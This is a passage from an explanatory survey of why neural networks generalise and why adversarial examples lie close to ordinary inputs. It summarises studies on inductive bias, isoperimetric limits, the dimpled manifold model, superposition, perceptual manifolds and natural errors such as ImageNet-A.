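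Such a classifier has to change its output very abruptly, so Odunlami and colleagues also proved a guarantee for scores with a limited slope. If a network's score at a correctly classified training input is 2, and the score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, then the network's label cannot change within 0.5 units. The true label's log-odds must also have a limited slope. If they are 1 at that input and have the same maximum slope, the true label cannot change within 0.25 units. The network is therefore right throughout a ball of radius 0.25 around the input. The excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real input falls outside all such balls.

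This guarantee is hard to use for images. The balls are small if the network's score can change steeply, and nobody knows how abruptly the true labels change.

#### Moving the training data away

Odunlami and colleagues tested the theory by training networks on points from a disc and moving the disc away from the test points in stages. As the disc crossed the true boundary, a straight line, one class gradually disappeared from the training set, and the error rose steeply from the lowest possible rate to that of random guessing. At a shift of about 0.225, the best training runs still had the lowest possible error and the worst did no better than guessing, although all the runs had the same kind of data and the same true boundary.

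When the researchers moved the disc along the line, both classes stayed in the training set. The typical network still did better than chance once the training and test points no longer overlapped, but results varied widely between runs. So whether training succeeds depends on how the gap in the data lies relative to the true boundary, which is unknown in practice.

To show that the worst case exists, the researchers then added real points with the wrong labels to the training data. The resulting network came within 0.17 percentage points of the lowest possible error on synthetic data and within 0.16 points of the highest possible error on real data.

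They repeated this with images. They had a model caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the captions to four image generators, which produced 32,200 counterparts. Another network could tell the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly, though many of the generated ones looked like photographs. Classifiers trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones misclassified at most 0.5% of the synthetic images and up to 99.25% of the real ones. If the two kinds of image had overlapped much, the contradictory labels would have made this impossible.

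Odunlami and colleagues stress that they trained these networks to fail, and that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce one. They also trained 90 networks of different designs on synthetic images alone. Those with lower error on synthetic images usually had lower error on real ones too. For the image generator where this relationship was strongest, differences in synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error. Synthetic tests are therefore useful for ranking networks, but they don't show how large the real error will be, so the researchers still recommend testing on real data.

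The synthetic images seem to miss most of the real distribution, so the data alone cannot explain this relationship. Odunlami and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. They do not explain why this bias works as well as it does.

### Countless functions fit the data

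The number of classifiers that fit a training set is usually enormous. Suppose an input consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, which gives 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the training set labels 10,000 of them. Each of the other 1,038,576 inputs can have either of two labels, so 2 to the power of 1,038,576 classifiers fit the training set perfectly. Exactly half of these classifiers mislabel any given input outside the training set.

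Some people who worry about advanced AI make a similar argument about AI systems in general. Many different systems would behave well in training, and most of them are not what the designers intended. Training will therefore probably produce one that behaves in unintended ways in new situations.

The better CIFAR-10 networks in Somepalli and colleagues' experiments labeled about 95% of test images correctly. If training picked at random among all the classifiers that fit the training data, as this counting argument implies when taken literally, accuracy on new images would be no better than chance, or about 10% with ten labels. So the number of classifiers that fit matters much less than how likely training is to find each one.

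The writer and programmer Zack M. Davis makes this objection and offers an explanation of why networks do so well. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions tend to correspond to more settings than complicated ones. For example, if a function needs only three of a network's hundred hidden units, the other 97 can stay switched off, and many of their weights can take almost any value. A function that needs all hundred units constrains far more of the weights. Gradient descent is therefore more likely to end up at a simple function, even though the network could represent vastly more complicated ones that fit the same data.

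Several findings support Davis's view. Hanin and Rolnick's trained networks had far fewer linear regions than their architecture allowed. Davis also cites experiments in which a continuous path of low-loss weights connected the results of separate training runs, and others in which models trained on different data developed similar internal representations. Both suggest that the outcome depends more on the architecture and the data than on chance. However, Somepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks still disagreed on about 16% of the points in planes through training images, and the disc experiments show that separate runs can differ far more when the training data don't cover part of the problem.

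The main reply to Davis is that the simplest function that fits the data need not be the intended one. In the pneumonia records, "asthma lowers the risk of death" is a simple rule that fits very well. The intended rule is more complicated because it has to separate the danger of the illness from the effect of the treatment. Here a preference for simplicity makes the error more likely. Several simple functions may also fit the same data, as in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' artificial dataset, where either of two features is sufficient on its own.

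Davis largely accepts this. He objects to the counting argument as an explanation, but he shares the worry about advanced AI. He thinks the danger is that people may not know which training data would produce the behaviour they want, not that training is likely to pick a bizarre function at random. Better data would hardly help if training were close to random, but if training reliably finds simple functions, designers can study which ones fit their data and add examples that rule out the wrong ones.

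Davis's critics reply that a tendency towards simplicity is too weak to count as a safeguard, and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who says the data are sufficient. Nobody can currently meet that burden with a theorem, because no definition of simplicity predicts what networks learn. For example, a rule that looks at 10 of 100 yes-or-no answers and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd takes one sentence to state, but is very hard to learn from examples, especially if some of the labels are wrong. A guess that includes nine of the right ten answers and one wrong one agrees with the true rule on exactly half of all inputs, so it is no more accurate than chance. Predicting how a protein folds seems far more complicated, yet networks have learned to do it well. Functions that are simple for a network are evidently not always short to describe, and researchers still have to find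 out by experiment which functions networks tend to learn.

The result therefore depends mostly on which examples are chosen. Enough records of asthmatic pneumonia patients who did not receive intensive care would have made the misleading rule fit badly, however simple it was. But someone would have had to suspect the rule before they could know those records were missing.

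## Why does the boundary run so close to ordinary inputs?

Paiton and colleagues found an ordinary network's boundary within 0.25 of nearly every CIFAR-10 image they tested, but random noise usually has to move an image many times farther than that to change its label. An explanation therefore has to account for a boundary that is very close in some directions and far in nearly all others.

### What errors in noise imply

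Gaussian noise of size σ shifts every colour value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. If the boundary near an image is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the input has. It exceeds 2.33σ in 1% of cases, so if a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, its boundary must be 2.33σ away. For any error rate μ below one half, the distance is

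r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

The length of the whole noise vector is about σ√n, so it grows with the number of dimensions n. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. In three dimensions, typical noise has length 0.17 and the boundary is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the boundary is still 0.23 away, but typical noise has length 5.54. The shortest change that crosses the boundary is then 24 times shorter than noise that crosses it only 1% of the time, even though the boundary is flat.

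Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested how well this rule predicts the distance to them. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction, both for networks trained normally and for those trained on noisy images. The largest departure was in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose boundary was farther away than the rule predicts.

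The rule is less reliable for a single image. Adding noise of size 0.08 to one photograph of a panda led the network to label 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the rule predicts that the poodle boundary is 0.246 away from the photograph, and a search found it at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away.

Errors lie about as close to ordinary inputs as we should expect, given how often networks err in noise. But we still need to explain why they err in noise so often. Training on noisy images only partly reduces these errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to 0.15 classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, but only 77.5% of test images with the same kind of noise.

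### Many small spots or a few large ones

An error rate is the share of inputs a classifier gets wrong, and the same share can be close to every input or far from most of them. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of a unit square wrong. If the errors form one disc in the middle, a random point is about 0.33 from the nearest error on average. If they form 10,000 tiny discs on a regular grid, the average is about 0.0033. So it seems we can't infer the distance to the nearest error from a low error rate unless we know how the errors are arranged.

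In high dimensions the arrangement can matter much less, because even a single large spot may be close to nearly everything. Take a sphere of radius 1, like the inner one in the concentric-spheres experiment. In three dimensions, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface ends 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share ends only about 0.10 above it. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.045, and nearly all of the surface lies within a few times that distance of the equator. A typical point is therefore about 0.10 from the cap, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

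An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compact a set of a given size can be, establishes that the cap is the best case. Any other arrangement of the same amount of error is at least as close to the average point. Gilmer and colleagues used this to prove that any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere has an average distance to its nearest error of at most

O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n).

For a fixed accuracy, the limit on the distance shrinks like 1/√n. In tests on 60 trained networks of three designs, with one to eight hidden layers, the measured distances were always close to this limit. To double the distance from its value at 1% error, a classifier has to cut its error rate to about two in a million.

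On the sphere, isoperimetry answers the objection completely. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) summarises earlier results that give similar limits for points spread evenly through a ball or a cube. But Gilmer and colleagues used handwritten digits to show that these limits don't carry over to every distribution. MNIST images vary far more in some directions than in others. If all the errors lay beyond a flat cut across one of the directions with the most variation, they could make up 1% of digits and still be 6.59 away on average. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3. When the cut was across a direction with little variation, one set of errors contained just 0.01% of digits but was 0.084 away on average. The objection therefore stands for digits, and today's error rates leave room for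 a much more distant boundary.

Ford and colleagues applied the isoperimetric inequality to noisy copies of a single photograph, because the distribution of these copies is known, unlike that of photographs in general. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of the copies, at least half of them must lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The five networks they tested came close to this limit.

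The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph. With σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, the noise almost always has a length between 5.3 and 5.8. Suppose a classifier is wrong about everything more than 5.71 from the photograph and right about everything nearer. It misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, and a typical copy is about 0.17 from an error, but the photograph is 5.71 from one. One adversarially trained MNIST network behaved a little like this. Its boundary was farther from the clean digits, but it did no better in noise. For clean images, the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the boundary depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which has been observed in trained networks but not proved.

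The link is still useful in practice. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks follow. None of them reduced errors on noisy inputs, so a simple noise test could have exposed the problem.

The boundary can be close to an input even before training. Daniely studies networks with random weights that label an input by the sign of its score. In one version, reversing the sign of every input value reverses the score, so half of all rotated versions of an input get each label. By isoperimetry, most of these versions are near an input with the other label. Because the weights are random, no rotation is special, so the same is probably true of the original input. For a fully connected network with 3,072 input values, the theorem gives at least a 90% chance that some change of 18% of the input's length flips the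 label. For a convolutional network, the dimension in the bound is the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has three, which is too few for the bound to be useful.

### Excessive linearity

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01. If an attacker moves every colour value by 8 steps out of 255 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically change the score by only 0.017. The attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random effect grows only with the square root of that number, which explains why adversarial changes affect the score so much more than noise does.

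Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks are much more effective when they take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time. If linearity were the whole explanation, an attack that calculates the gradient once and takes a single step should work about as well. The boundary's bends must therefore matter, as the curvature measurements suggest. Linearity also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to faint patterns.

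### Useful features that people ignore

One possible reason is that faint patterns help to predict the label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain "non-robust features", which are useful for classification but easy to alter without a person noticing. Their best-known experiment had three steps, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, set out for the version where each class turns into the next:

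1. Train a network on the CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Alter each image slightly so that this network mislabels it in a fixed pattern, with birds becoming cats, cats becoming deer, and so on.
3. Train a new network on the altered images alone, using the wrong labels.

In the new training set, every image that looks like a cat is labelled "deer". Yet the new network labelled a large share of the unaltered cat images as cats.

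Suppose a cat has a visible feature u = 1 and a faint feature v = 0.1, and a dog has u = −1 and v = −0.1. A network computes the score u + 20v and classifies positive scores as cats, so a cat scores 3. Lowering a cat's v by 0.16 brings its score to −0.2, so the network classifies it as a dog although u is unchanged. Raising a dog's v by 0.16 likewise gets it classified as a cat. The wrong labels on these altered inputs can be predicted from the sign of v or from the opposite of the sign of u. On unaltered inputs, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong, so the success of Ilyas and colleagues' new network suggests that it learned something like v.

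A newly trained network could use the adversarial changes to classify real images, which is hard to reconcile with the view that these changes exploit only accidental defects of one network. However, the result doesn't identify the faint features, and other explanations can also account for it.

### Directions off the data manifold

Training doesn't constrain how the boundary tilts in directions where the training images don't vary, as with the first section's classifier that used the sign of 0.1u + v. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's work on the data manifold offers a similar explanation.

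Shamir and colleagues propose that training actively uses the spare directions. In their dimpled manifold model, natural images lie on something like a horizontal sheet in a room. The boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that take it just below the cats and just above the dogs. They argue that gradient descent finds this boundary more easily than a vertical wall between the cats and the dogs, which would need sharp turns within the sheet. A tiny step down then takes a cat across the boundary, and the step looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the ways real images differ.

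They also use the model to explain the experiment with wrong labels. The attack moves cats down and birds up, and then the lowered cats are relabelled "deer" and the raised birds "cat". A new boundary that passes below everything labelled "cat" and above everything else is close to the original.

To test the model, Shamir and colleagues first made artificial images from 128 numbers each, so they knew the manifold exactly. They divided the length of each adversarial step by the length of its part along the manifold. A random direction gives a ratio of about 4.9. On two curved manifolds, the ratios were 33 and 18, so the steps were almost perpendicular to the manifold. On a flat manifold with a flat division between the classes, the ratio was 1, so the network did not use the directions off the manifold.

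For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it. The table gives the same ratio and how much farther an attack had to go when restricted to the manifold.

| Images | Ratio for adversarial changes | Ratio for random directions | Extra distance for attacks along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 3.6 times |
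| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.7 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which adversarial changes were more nearly perpendicular to the manifold than random directions are. The last column is less convincing than it looks, because a flat boundary facing a random direction would produce much the same numbers, those in the column for random directions. The results therefore support a weaker claim, that networks respond to changes off the manifold about as readily as to changes along it, although all the images they have to classify lie near it. Attacks along the manifold also changed images in ways that made visual sense, such as adding a loop to a 7 to make a 9.

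An input can cross the boundary without leaving the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues' ReLU network for the concentric spheres misclassified points on the spheres themselves, where every point is a possible example. A random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 from the nearest such error, whereas even the closest two of 10,000 random points there were 1.25 apart.

### Does gradient descent prefer fragile boundaries?

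Gradient descent's bias towards a large score margin does not guarantee a large distance between inputs and the boundary, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' artificial dataset showed. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites work by Frei and colleagues, and by Melamed and colleagues, that describes settings in which this bias leads to a boundary provably closer to the data than it has to be. It also cites Min and Vidal's proof that networks with a modified ReLU reach robust boundaries on data that form clusters.

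Smorodinsky and colleagues asked how long training takes when the bias does lead to the best boundary. Their network has one input and two hidden units:

score = relu(w₁x + b₁) − relu(w₂x + b₂)

It trains on just two examples, a negative one at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1, so the best boundary is at x = 0, one unit from both. Once each unit responds to only one of the examples, the boundary is at

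x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as ln t, where t is the number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that for almost every starting point with a low enough loss, the gap between the actual distance and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t.

Suppose training starts with w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2, no biases and a step size of 0.1. The boundary begins exactly at 0 but moves away as the biases grow. It is still about 0.15 from the best position after 10,000 steps, and about 0.085 after 10 million. In more than 10% of the successful simulation runs, the numerator was converging to a value of at least 1. Getting within 0.01 of the best boundary then requires a denominator of about 100, which takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰ steps.

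This proof shows slowness, not a preference for fragile boundaries. Even when the boundary is 0.15 out of place, the network keeps 85% of the best possible distance, a far smaller loss than in image classifiers. With only one input dimension, the model also cannot have a boundary that is close in a few directions and distant in the rest. The proofs about fragile limits support this explanation better, but they apply only to particular kinds of data.

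### Superposition

In superposition, each feature is a direction in the space of unit outputs, and the directions overlap slightly to make room for more features than units. The overlaps cause only small errors when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features together so that the errors add up.

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible, so that two features typically overlap by about 0.2. An attacker can change the reading of one target feature by about 2 (99 × 0.1 × 0.2) by shifting each of the other 99 features by 0.1 in whichever direction helps. Together, these shifts have a length of only about 1, and they leave the target feature itself unchanged. In a deep network, the attacker can repeat this at every layer.

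Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 and try to restore them. Such networks develop more superposition when each input number is nonzero less often, so they varied this frequency across 30 networks. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the superposition and roughly halved the average overlap between features.

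Superposition could only be measured indirectly in ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier. Sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's internal state with a few active features at a time, were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. A many-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, whereas a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

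Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they tested cause and effect there in only one direction. Adversarial training changes many things about a network, and some other change could make its internal state easier to describe. The small networks also reconstruct numbers rather than classify inputs, so their "vulnerability" is a larger output error and involves no decision boundary.

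### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues look at everything a network accepts as a member of a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for class c as

{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

This is the set of all images with D colour values between 0 and 1 to which the network assigns class c with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of c, until that probability passes 0.9.

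They estimate the dimension of a set of samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the set's main directions. If the variance is equal in two directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2. The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest, since these become more alike as the dimension grows. It gives only a lower bound for the networks, because a high-dimensional set needs far more samples than anyone can collect.

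| Images and network | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary WideResNet | about 3,060 of 3,072 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | over 130,000 of 150,528 | about 20 |
| Full-size images, CLIP | over 135,000 of 150,528 | about 20 |

The nearest-neighbour method gives at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the figure was no different for a meaningless string of letters than for "a photo of a bedroom".

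Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set leaves little room to be far from it, so every image is close to every class. They make this exact for an ellipsoid with d dimensions at a random position in the unit cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 per dimension in squared distance, on average. Every dimension that the ellipsoid lacks contributes this full amount, while in the other d dimensions the ellipsoid extends a distance R towards the point. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

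Those figures correspond to distances of about 22 and 7. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each colour value by up to 8 steps, which moves the image a distance of at most 1.7, so the ellipsoid reproduces the trend but not the tiny distances. High dimension alone also doesn't make a set close to most points. A ball of radius 0.001 has all 3,072 dimensions and is still far from almost everything, which is why the formula includes R.

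#### The test on 18 networks

If the explanation is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have perceptual manifolds that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from random points. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%, and both held. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, still far above 10. The squared distance from random noise rose from nearly zero for the largest manifolds to about 600 for the smallest. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter.

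The samples changed too. Those from ordinary networks looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer classes had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some of their samples showed recognisable animals. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios of about 1,400 to 3,000 and produced nothing recognisable.

This is a correlation, because nobody trained the networks to have smaller perceptual manifolds and adversarial training changes much else. The fixed threshold of 0.9 also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of 95% or more, but robust ones typically give them only 60 to 70%. A robust network's perceptual manifold therefore leaves out most real images of the class and contains only images that the network classifies with unusually high confidence. Some of the fall in dimension and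 the rise in distance could come from this lower confidence. For example, halving all of a network's logits would shrink its perceptual manifolds without moving its boundary or removing any adversarial examples.

#### Is the comparison like for like?

The comparison counts every input that the network would label confidently, but only dataset images for humans. A person would also confidently label a cat photograph with faint noise added, and that noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, the set of inputs that a person would label confidently therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, as does the network's set. This is true even of the most robust network, because its probabilities change continuously, so every input above the threshold has a small ball of neighbours that are also above it. The figure of 3,060 describes how evenly the samples spread out.

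Adding faint noise to the human side would hardly change the participation ratio. If the noise added 5% to the total variance, the ratio would rise from 10 to about 11. The nearest-neighbour estimate could change much more if the sample contained many noisy copies of each photograph, because the nearest neighbours would then be copies of the same photograph and the estimate would mostly reflect the dimension of the noise.

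The starting point makes a bigger difference. In an ordinary network, a small change to random noise passes the threshold, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which is generated to spread evenly in all directions. A fair test would sample the human set the same way, starting from noise and changing it until a person recognises a cat. If that happens when the picture is half noise and half photograph, and colour values in photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25, the participation ratio would be about 54. That is several times the published figure for natural images but still far below 3,060.

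So the comparison overstates the gap, but the gap is probably real. Ordinary networks classify images that look like pure noise to people with more than 90% confidence, and such images are close to almost any starting point. This finding doesn't depend on any measure of dimension.

### Which explanations can be true together?

The noise calculation is compatible with all the other explanations, because it relates nearby errors to errors in noise without identifying the cause of either. A large perceptual manifold also describes the network's fragility more than it explains it, since useful faint features, unconstrained directions and superposition could each produce such a manifold.

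High dimension alone cannot explain why the boundary is so close. Adversarially trained networks classify the same 3,072-dimensional images, yet their boundaries are several times farther from those images. This also counts against the idea that the data or the architecture alone makes such a close boundary inevitable.

The useful-features and dimpled-manifold explanations differ on whether natural images vary in the directions to which networks are most sensitive. If images didn't vary in those directions, removing them from an image wouldn't affect a network's accuracy. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 27%, so natural images do vary in some of those directions. This supports the useful-features explanation for fine detail, but networks may also be sensitive in other directions that the data doesn't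 constrain.

Superposition isn't necessary for a close boundary, because a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can have one without any hidden features to overlap. Daniely's random networks show that training isn't necessary either. But either may still be the main cause in some networks. For image classifiers, the most informative experiment would be to reduce superposition while keeping the data and the training objective the same, then measure how far the boundary moves. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

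## Should errors also be expected among natural inputs?

If the boundary runs close to ordinary images, an attacker can push one across it with a small change. That alone doesn't mean that unaltered images will land on the wrong side, because natural images rarely vary in the exact directions an attacker would choose. The case for expecting natural errors needs its own argument:

1. A finite training set fixes the boundary only approximately.
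2. New natural inputs fall in the gaps between the training examples.
3. Nothing in training guarantees that the learned boundary agrees with the true one in those gaps.
4. Some natural inputs therefore lie between the two boundaries, and the network mislabels them.

### What the argument proves

Step 4 doesn't quite follow from the other three. The lack of a guarantee is not yet an error, and a good inductive bias could make the boundaries agree anyway. The argument needs the further premise that the two boundaries differ somewhere the data distribution has a real chance of producing an input. This is true of practically every trained network, and the conclusion is then

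P(network's label ≠ true label) > 0,

where P is the probability under the data distribution. In other words, the error rate is not zero. Any test score below 100% shows the same thing, provided the test labels are right. The conclusion also puts no figure on the error rate. Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network for the concentric spheres satisfied every step of the argument, but with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, nobody would ever meet one of its errors by chance.

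The error rate also doesn't show how bad the errors are. Suppose an input is a single number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true boundary is at 0.5. A network with its boundary at 0.51 mislabels 1% of inputs, all within 0.01 of the true boundary. A second network has a boundary at 0.5 but mislabels everything from 0.20 to 0.21. It also gets 1% of inputs wrong, but these are at least 0.29 from the true boundary. If u measured how much a picture looks like a cat, people would be unsure how to label the pictures the first network gets wrong, but they would find the second network's errors absurd.

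Training data make such an isolated error unlikely if they cover the area well. The chance that none of 100 random examples falls between 0.20 and 0.21 is 37%, but for 1,000 examples it is 0.004%. The error can still remain if such inputs are much rarer in training than in use, or if the input has very many dimensions.

People who distrust deep networks usually expect something stronger, that a search can find natural inputs that are easy for people but that the network gets wrong with high confidence. None of these properties follows from the four steps. An input is easy for people only if it is far from the true boundary, so the network would have to be wrong there, as in the stretch around 0.2. The network would be confident only if the wrong label also had a large score margin there.

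To find errors among natural inputs, either the errors must be common enough to turn up by chance, or the search method must move towards them while staying within natural inputs. At an error rate of one in a thousand, someone has to check about 1,000 inputs to find an error.

*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) defines a "natural adversarial image" as a misclassified image that an imperceptible change would correct. Such an image is close to the learned boundary but can be far from the true one. An ordinary network's boundary is close to nearly every image, so most of its errors probably meet this definition, including absurd ones.

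### Curves with known labels

Nobody can measure how far a photograph is from the true boundary between cats and dogs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) therefore uses artificial images whose true labels a computer can work out. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself.

A program generates 1,200 random numbers and calculates 100 points along a curve from them. It determines the label from these points and then draws the picture. Because 100 points have 200 coordinates, the pictures occupy at most 200 of the 3,600 dimensions of the input space. The researchers could move along the data manifold by changing the random numbers, and recalculate the true label after each change.

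A ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, classified 98.75% of the test pictures correctly after training on 66 million of these pictures without repeating any. The task is harder than this result suggests, since the same network reached only 89.35% with about 33,000 training pictures and 97.95% with about 2 million.

To measure how far a picture was from the true boundary, Kindermans and Staats changed its random numbers by nine different amounts and recorded the smallest change that reversed the true label. A second network, trained on another kind of curve, chose the direction of the change so that the tested network's errors would not distort the measurement. The true boundary was within the smallest distance, 0.01875, for 53% of the misclassified pictures but only 6% of all pictures. The network therefore misclassified about 11% of the pictures within that distance and about 0.6%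 of the rest. Many of the misclassified pictures were also hard for people to classify, because it was difficult to see where the curve crossed itself.

These distances are again upper limits, so more than 53% of the errors may be close to the true boundary, though the share for pictures in general may also be higher than measured.

The researchers then attacked the network in two ways. One attack could change any pixel, while the other could change only the random numbers used to generate the curve, which kept the picture on the manifold. The pixel changes had a length of 0.15, which, spread evenly, is less than one step per pixel on a 0–255 scale. They also tested a network trained on pictures with added noise.

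| Training pictures | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 98.75% |
| Clean | Along the manifold, at the most effective size | 94.8% |
| Clean | Any pixels | 12.86% |
| With added noise | Any pixels | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the manifold cut the error rate from 87% to about 5%. Training with noise instead cut it to 7%. According to Kindermans and Staats, noise has this effect because it inflates the manifold until it includes the attacked pictures. In both cases, the pictures that still caused errors tended to be nearer the true boundary than typical pictures, whereas the pixel attack on the first network worked on almost any picture, including easy ones.

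The restricted attack is the better evidence, because noise changes the whole training problem and could move the boundary for other reasons. Noise also helped much less when Ford and colleagues tried it on photographs. Even with the curves, it helped less at a resolution of 120 by 120 pixels, where doubling the length of the attack to match the larger picture reduced accuracy to 88.5%. But errors on the manifold became rarer at this resolution, and accuracy was 98.6% under the most effective attack.

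For natural inputs, this study supports the weak conclusion and counts against much of the strong one. Errors remained after training on 66 million examples. Searching along the manifold raised the error rate about fourfold, but most of the errors it found were on inputs that people also found hard. A few errors, though, were relatively far from the true boundary, and the researchers accept that these could count as truly adversarial.

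The conditions were also unusually favourable. Every label was correct, the training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and the main test used the same kind of curve as the training. The set-up didn't make any kind of picture common in use but rare in training. The study shows that blatant errors on natural inputs are avoidable in principle, but it doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary photographs avoid them.

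### Searching the manifold with fewer examples

With less data, errors on the manifold are easier to find. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. They used handwritten characters, clothes, and an artificial set made by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They knew the manifold exactly for the letters. For the other images, they trained one generative model per class to turn a short list of numbers into a picture, and treated everything the model could produce as that class's manifold.

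Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires the true label to stay more probable than any other, so turning a 5 into a real 6 doesn't qualify. Searching through the lists of numbers produced meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, which left the manifold at almost a right angle.

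The on-manifold search succeeded less often as the networks trained on more images and their test error fell. Unrestricted pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before, except against adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that resisting attacks on the manifold is essentially the same as generalising well. In support of this, training on adversarial examples from the manifold also reduced test error, most clearly when there were few training images.

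Calling the two "essentially the same" goes too far, because a guided search can find errors too rare to show up in a test, as it did on the concentric spheres. The search's success rate and the test error fell together in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, but one can't replace the other when the error rate is tiny.

Kindermans and Staats object instead that Stutz and colleagues gave each class a separate manifold, although a handwritten 1 and a 7 can look identical. This leaves no true boundary on the manifold from which to measure an error's distance, so the method cannot distinguish an understandable mistake from an absurd one. Some of the generated images, especially the faces, were also unrealistic.

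The two studies largely agree once we allow for the amount of data. In both, errors occur on the manifold and are expected to become rarer with more examples. But Stutz and colleagues' largest training set was more than 1,600 times smaller than the one for the curves, and most practical problems have far fewer than 66 million correctly labelled examples.

### Photographs chosen because a network failed

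The simplest way to find errors among real photographs is to collect many and keep those that a network gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built the ImageNet-A collection this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a serious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded photographs of these classes from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label their own pictures.

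Two versions of ResNet-50 each classified ten different crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either network labeled any crop correctly or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. To keep the errors varied, they allowed at most 15 photographs with the same confusion between classes. Finally, graduate students checked the remaining photographs by hand and kept clear ones that showed only one of the classes.

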